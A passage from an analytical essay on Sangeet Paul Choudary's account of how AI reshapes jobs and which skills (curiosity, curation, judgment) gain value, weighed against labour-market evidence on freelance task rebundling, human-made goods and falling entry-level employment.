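Gans also finds that AI can regroup tasks without automating any of them, if it reduces the context people lose when they hand work over. Gradual improvements can noticeably change what a job contains, even when the firm would save little by redrawing the job's boundaries. Sudden reorganisation comes when standard interfaces arrive or the number of jobs changes, which fits Choudary's container example well. Gans argues that pay after a job breaks up depends on whether the firm combines the remaining tasks into one broad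 role or several specialist ones. A skill that added nothing to the old wage can become the main thing workers are paid for in the new role.

### What has changed in jobs so far

The evidence that people's tasks have changed is stronger than the evidence that employers have regrouped those tasks into new jobs. OpenAI classified work-related ChatGPT messages by the occupation that usually does the activity, and found that 43.5% of those it could classify this way belonged to an occupation other than the user's own. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, cite this as a sign that people are attempting a wider range of work. This resembles the spread of typing from typists to other workers, but a marketer who asks ChatGPT for code hasn't necessarily taken over a programmer's duties.

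Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. The gap suggests that something other than writing code now limits output, perhaps testing or deciding what to build. This fits Choudary's idea of a moving constraint, but it doesn't show that companies have reorganised programmers' jobs around the new one. Humlum and Vestergaard found steady hours and earnings in Denmark, but that doesn't rule out regrouping, since people can exchange tasks without working longer or earning more.

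Job advertisements come closer to showing what employers want one person to do. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) finds that Chinese ads increasingly list technical work alongside coordination, documentation and compliance. But employers often copy stock phrases about coordination and reporting into their ads, and the paper warns against treating the pattern as evidence of job redesign.

The most direct evidence comes from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Chin and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Upwork, used postings up to the end of 2025 to see which tasks clients requested together. They counted a pair of tasks as uncommon if it had appeared in fewer than 200 postings before generative AI. On average, uncommon pairs made up 8.4% of the task pairs in AI-related postings and 2.4% in other postings. Nearly all of these uncommon pairs combined tasks that clients had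 often requested separately. For example, a client might now want the same person to generate a video with AI, edit it and add motion graphics.

This regrouping is real but small. AI-related postings contained slightly more tasks than others, 3.35 on average against 3.19, and more than 90% of their task pairs were already established. A posting counts as AI-related if the employer wants AI skills or tools, or wants someone to improve AI's output, so some unusual combinations are to be expected. Most of the new pairs join AI work to traditional work, and the researchers caution against concluding that AI has broadly caused traditional tasks to recombine with each other.

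In the same postings, fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related work than for other work in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. Clients were mostly buying more of the freelancers' time.

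## Which skills Choudary expects to gain value, and the advice to professionals

If jobs form around whatever is scarce, professionals need to know what will be scarce once AI is good at knowledge work. Choudary answers this most fully in the 2025 essay *Humans as 'luxury goods' in the age of AI*, which breaks knowledge work into a chain of curiosity, knowledge, curation and judgment. He argues that as AI makes knowledge abundant, value moves to the other three.

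### The knowledge chain

Choudary uses *curiosity* to mean choosing which question to pursue, which depends on seeing what limits the result. His example is the Wright brothers, who worked on controlling an aircraft while most of their rivals tried to build stronger engines. *Knowledge* supplies the possible answers. *Curation* is deciding which of them to put forward, as a museum curator picks a few objects from thousands. *Judgment* is making the final decision and bearing the consequences, so an adviser who loses nothing when the advice fails hasn't exercised it.

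Suppose a retailer is considering opening shops in Poland, and AI cuts the market research from three weeks to an afternoon. Someone still has to decide whether Poland was the right country to research, which findings matter and whether to sign the leases. The retailer can now research many more countries, so it needs more of this judgment and may pay more for people who exercise it well.

Choudary also claims that bad questions do more harm as answers become easier to get. In one respect they do less, because a bad question that used to waste three weeks now wastes an afternoon. The bigger problem is reading time, since an analyst who can get 20 reports by lunchtime would need ten hours to read them properly at half an hour each. This is a stronger reason to value curation than curiosity.

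### The sommelier and the caregiver

Something has intrinsic value if it matters to someone, but it has economic value only if it is also scarce and people want to buy it. Choudary's main example is a bottle of wine that costs $80 in a shop and $400 in a restaurant. Anyone can look up the label on a phone, so facts about the wine are as useful as ever but hard to sell. The sommelier sells reassurance, which makes an unsure diner feel like a connoisseur. Diners will pay for that reassurance, and it is scarce because few people hold the credentials of the Court of Master Sommeliers.

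But the restaurant collects the extra $320, which also has to cover rent and the kitchen, so the price gap doesn't show what the sommelier earns. By Choudary's reasoning about Shein, the sommelier gets a good share only if the restaurant would struggle to replace them.

Choudary expects caregivers to earn little, even though he accepts that AI can't truly replace them and that an ageing population will need many more. He thinks platforms will match families with caregivers as Uber matches passengers with drivers, and will reward only what the algorithm measures. A caregiver's patience may therefore earn nothing extra, even if it is what an old person values most.

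Employment in care work is growing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* now shows larger job gains for American home health aides aged 22 to 25 than for older aides. That fits Choudary's expectation of more caring jobs but doesn't test his prediction about pay. Home care in the United States already paid badly before platforms arrived, partly because public insurance sets much of the price. Saurabh Mukherjea's opposite forecast, that care workers will earn more, depends on demand growing faster than the number of people willing to do the work.

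### Luxury workers and costly signals

Choudary's "luxury worker" is a professional whom clients hire for the questions they ask, the choices and decisions they make, and the confidence that comes with their name. He borrows the idea from the economist Thorstein Veblen, who observed that some buyers want a luxury more when its price rises, because the price confers status. Choudary expects a small group of these workers to do well while clients treat most other consultants as interchangeable.

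Clients can't inspect judgment before they buy it, so they look for signals of it. Choudary argues that a signal is useful only if it is too hard for most people to send. A peacock's tail works this way because a weak bird couldn't spare the energy to grow one. Anyone can easily post a list of bestsellers, so the list isn't evidence of taste.

A difficult or risky action is good evidence of skill only if it is harder or riskier for people who lack the skill. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of education as a signal, employers can trust a degree because capable people need less effort to earn one. One of Choudary's examples, an adviser who recommends climate technology and also invests in it, meets this condition, since a poor judge of companies will lose more money on average. Another, leaving McKinsey in 2014 for an unknown AI start-up, is weaker because a reckless person could have taken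 the same risk, and people whose start-ups failed are less likely to tell the story.

### The advice

Choudary's advice is scattered across essays and interviews, but it comes down to four steps:

1. Find the constraint that makes the work valuable. Clients may be paying for rare knowledge, for speed or for someone to take responsibility.
2. Ask whether AI removes that constraint, for instance by letting clients do the work themselves.
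3. Look for the new constraint, which may be in a different part of the client's business.
4. Build a record of decisions, the risks they carried and how they turned out.

In July 2026 Choudary told The OSVerse that people who care about their work should assume that everything they know will lose its value. He advised them to bet on that outcome without trying to predict when it will happen, run small experiments, and revise the bet based on the results. He warned against waiting for guidance from employers, who are just as uncertain. But he thought that someone with only a few working years left could reasonably carry on as before. He also recommended choosing work that one enjoys enough to do for decades, and acknowledged that this takes some privilege.

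In the May 2026 post that launched the book's companion site, Choudary adds that professionals should stop treating the finished report or book as the unit of work. He wants them to store claims, examples and counterarguments separately and recombine them for each purpose. His model is the design software Figma. Adobe organised design around the file, while Figma organised it around elements such as buttons, so that changing a shared button updates every design that uses it. Similarly, a consultant could correct one market estimate and have the new figure appear in a client report, a board paper and a pricing tool.

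Choudary has collected more than 100,000 ideas over about 15 years and has used AI to link them into a map that shows him connections he missed. Few people have notes like these, and an employee's notes often belong to the employer. Such a collection could also help AI absorb its owner's skills faster, because it records their reasoning in a form a model can learn from.

### A copywriter works through the steps

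In a hypothetical example, a freelance copywriter charges a vitamin company £300 per product page. The company pays because nobody there can write clearly and quickly. AI can now draft a decent page for pennies, so that constraint has almost gone. Using AI to write faster won't help her for long, because the company can use it too.

The company now has 50 drafts and doesn't know which will sell or which make health claims that regulators forbid. She offers to choose, and agrees to forgo part of her fee unless the page she picks outsells the old one. That gives her a stake in the result, which Choudary's definition of judgment requires.

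Before each sales test of two pages, she writes down which one she expects to win. After ten tests she has been right seven times, which proves little, because someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 17% of the time. After 40 tests she has been right 28 times, which is still 70%, but a coin-tosser would do that well less than 1% of the time. It has taken her 40 tests to get a signal that a poor judge would find very hard to produce.

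### The case for human-made things

Choudary calls it a fallacy to assume that "people will always buy from people" and that the human touch will therefore protect workers. The economists Alex Imas and Adam Ozimek make a more careful case for demand for human work.

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas argues that cheap automated goods will leave people more to spend on what he calls the relational sector. This sector includes teaching, care, therapy, hospitality, crafts and other work in which the person is part of what the customer buys. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes. In the 2022 American spending survey, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for categories such as eating out and education.

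Imas also describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and of an AI-generated one by 21%. These figures measure the premium for exclusivity rather than for human work in general, so they support Choudary as much as Imas.

In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, written for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, Ozimek looks at jobs that could have been automated long ago. He notes that the player piano dates from 1895, but the United States now has more than 200,000 working musicians, the most since at least 1850. It also has 1.9 million waiters, although restaurants began using tablets for ordering and payment in 2013.

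A reader replied that the population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 but the number of musicians only two and a half times, so there are about half as many musicians per person as there were then. Ozimek's 67,500 travel agents are also what remains after a steep decline. These numbers show that demand for human workers can continue after automation, but not that the work pays well. Ozimek accepts that competition with AI could push some people's pay below what they would work for, and he proposes a wage subsidy. The subsidy addresses much the same problem as Choudary's caregiver example, in which people want the work done but the market pays little for it.

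Imas and Choudary can both be right, because Imas is mainly concerned with where spending and jobs go, and Choudary with what each worker earns. If AI halves the price of goods, a household that spends £30,000 on goods and £10,000 on human services saves £15,000 on the same goods. It might spend £9,000 of that on services, raising its services budget to £19,000. If the number of people doing this work doubles, their average earnings fall by 5%, although their money buys more because goods are cheaper.

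The example assumes that the household keeps its income. A Financial Times column in The Irish Times (2026) warns that if the gains from AI go to a small group, many workers could compete to please a few rich customers. The column adds that buyers often can't tell human work from AI work, so people willing to pay for human work may not get it. Imas doesn't promise that workers will keep their present share of national income. He points out that relational work already employs nearly 50 million Americans, but that total includes many low earners.

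Philip Trammell, who examines the long-run question in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, objected in a comment under Imas's essay that today's rich may be a poor guide to future spending. The rich have always bought more human performance than the poor, but modern societies spend almost none of their income on performers despite being far richer than medieval ones. Trammell thinks this is mostly because people keep inventing other things to buy. His example weakens Imas's inference from how rich people spend now, but doesn't refute Imas, whose category is much broader than performers.

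### Can AI learn judgment?

Choudary has taken different positions on whether judgment will stay scarce. In "Slow-burn AI" he argued that a platform could absorb a doctor's judgment along with the diagnosis. In his luxury goods essay, he calls judgment "difficult to commoditize" because it comes from hundreds of decisions made at personal risk, but he doesn't explain why his position changed.

AI may affect the two abilities in his definition differently. It can learn to choose well where it has data on many past decisions and their results, but it can't so easily take responsibility for the choice, for the reasons Garicano gives. If the AI's choice is nearly always right, though, any qualified person can approve it, and the fee for approving it will fall unless few people qualify.

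A record of decisions makes this harder to escape. The copywriter's 40 tests impress clients, but whoever runs the testing software can also use them as training examples, and a client could give the same 40 choices to an AI model and compare the scores. Choudary writes that measurability isn't why people trust judgment. If so, reputations for judgment are safest where results are hard to measure, as in corporate strategy, but a good record is also hardest to build there.

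AI may also reduce the value of curiosity. Choudary told The OSVerse that he can ask his map of ideas each morning for three surprising things. He still decides which to pursue, but the software now helps him find good questions.

### What happens if everyone follows the advice

Choudary acknowledges that few people can be luxury workers. He writes that judgment is "not evenly distributed", just as few soldiers become generals, and that a signal loses its value once everyone can send it. If 100 copywriters learn to run sales tests but their clients need only 20 people to do it, the other 80 have trained for work they can't get, and their competition drives down the fees of the 20. Cheaper pages might lead clients to run more tests, but there may still not be enough work for all 100.

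The advice can therefore help an individual who moves early without helping the whole occupation. When a skill is scarce and well paid, people move into it until the pay falls, unless something keeps them out, such as a licence requirement or the years it takes to gain experience. The need for experience is a problem for anyone just starting.

### Where beginners would get judgment

In Getting Smart's *Sangeet Paul Choudary on Reshuffle* (2025), Choudary says that people learn to curate only by working through the whole chain and seeing the results of their choices. By 2026 he feared that many beginners would never get that chance, because firms would find a capable AI easier to work with than an untrained person. He told The OSVerse that he didn't have very good advice for young people.

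American payroll data give some support to this fear. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, report that the employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had widened to 19% by June 2026, from the 13% they found a year earlier. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of economy-wide job losses.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that young people's employment fell 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew 10% in the least exposed, so nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the least exposed occupations. The decline occurred only in occupations where people use AI to automate work. Where they use it to assist their work, employment was flat or rising, and the gains went to experienced workers. This is in tension with Choudary's view that augmentation is the greater threat, although his claim was about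 pay rather than employment.

French data show a similar pattern in hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues find in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. But fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms.

Other researchers doubt that AI is the main cause. Brookings called the evidence inconclusive in a 2026 review. It cited Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found that unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations, and Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release and as interest rates rose. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo blames a labour market in which firms neither hire nor fire much, according to Fortune (2026).

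Eckhardt and Goldschlag's survey was too small to show much about narrow age groups, so their result is compatible with losses among the young. Iscenko and Millet's finding is a bigger problem, because AI can't have started a decline that began before people were using it widely. But rising interest rates in 2022 don't easily explain why the gap was still widening in 2026. In their November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also allowed for shocks to individual firms and still found a 16% gap. AI probably accounts for part of the decline, but these studies don't show how much.

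Employment figures also don't measure how much people learn once they are hired. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) suggests that a good internal assistant could give a new analyst immediate access to explanations and past work that used to take months to absorb. Choudary expects AI to give people personal feedback as they work. Both would help only people who are hired, and newcomers now compete with more experienced applicants. According to Indeed figures in *The Capability Transfer*, 30% of applications for entry-level jobs in May 2026 came from people with at least ten years' experience.

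Choudary's suggestion of small experiments is more useful in some occupations than in others. A young copywriter can spend £50 testing two advertisements for a friend's shop and learn from the result. A trainee auditor can't sign a company's accounts for practice. The rule that keeps the auditor's signature scarce therefore also means that someone has to hire and train future signatories.
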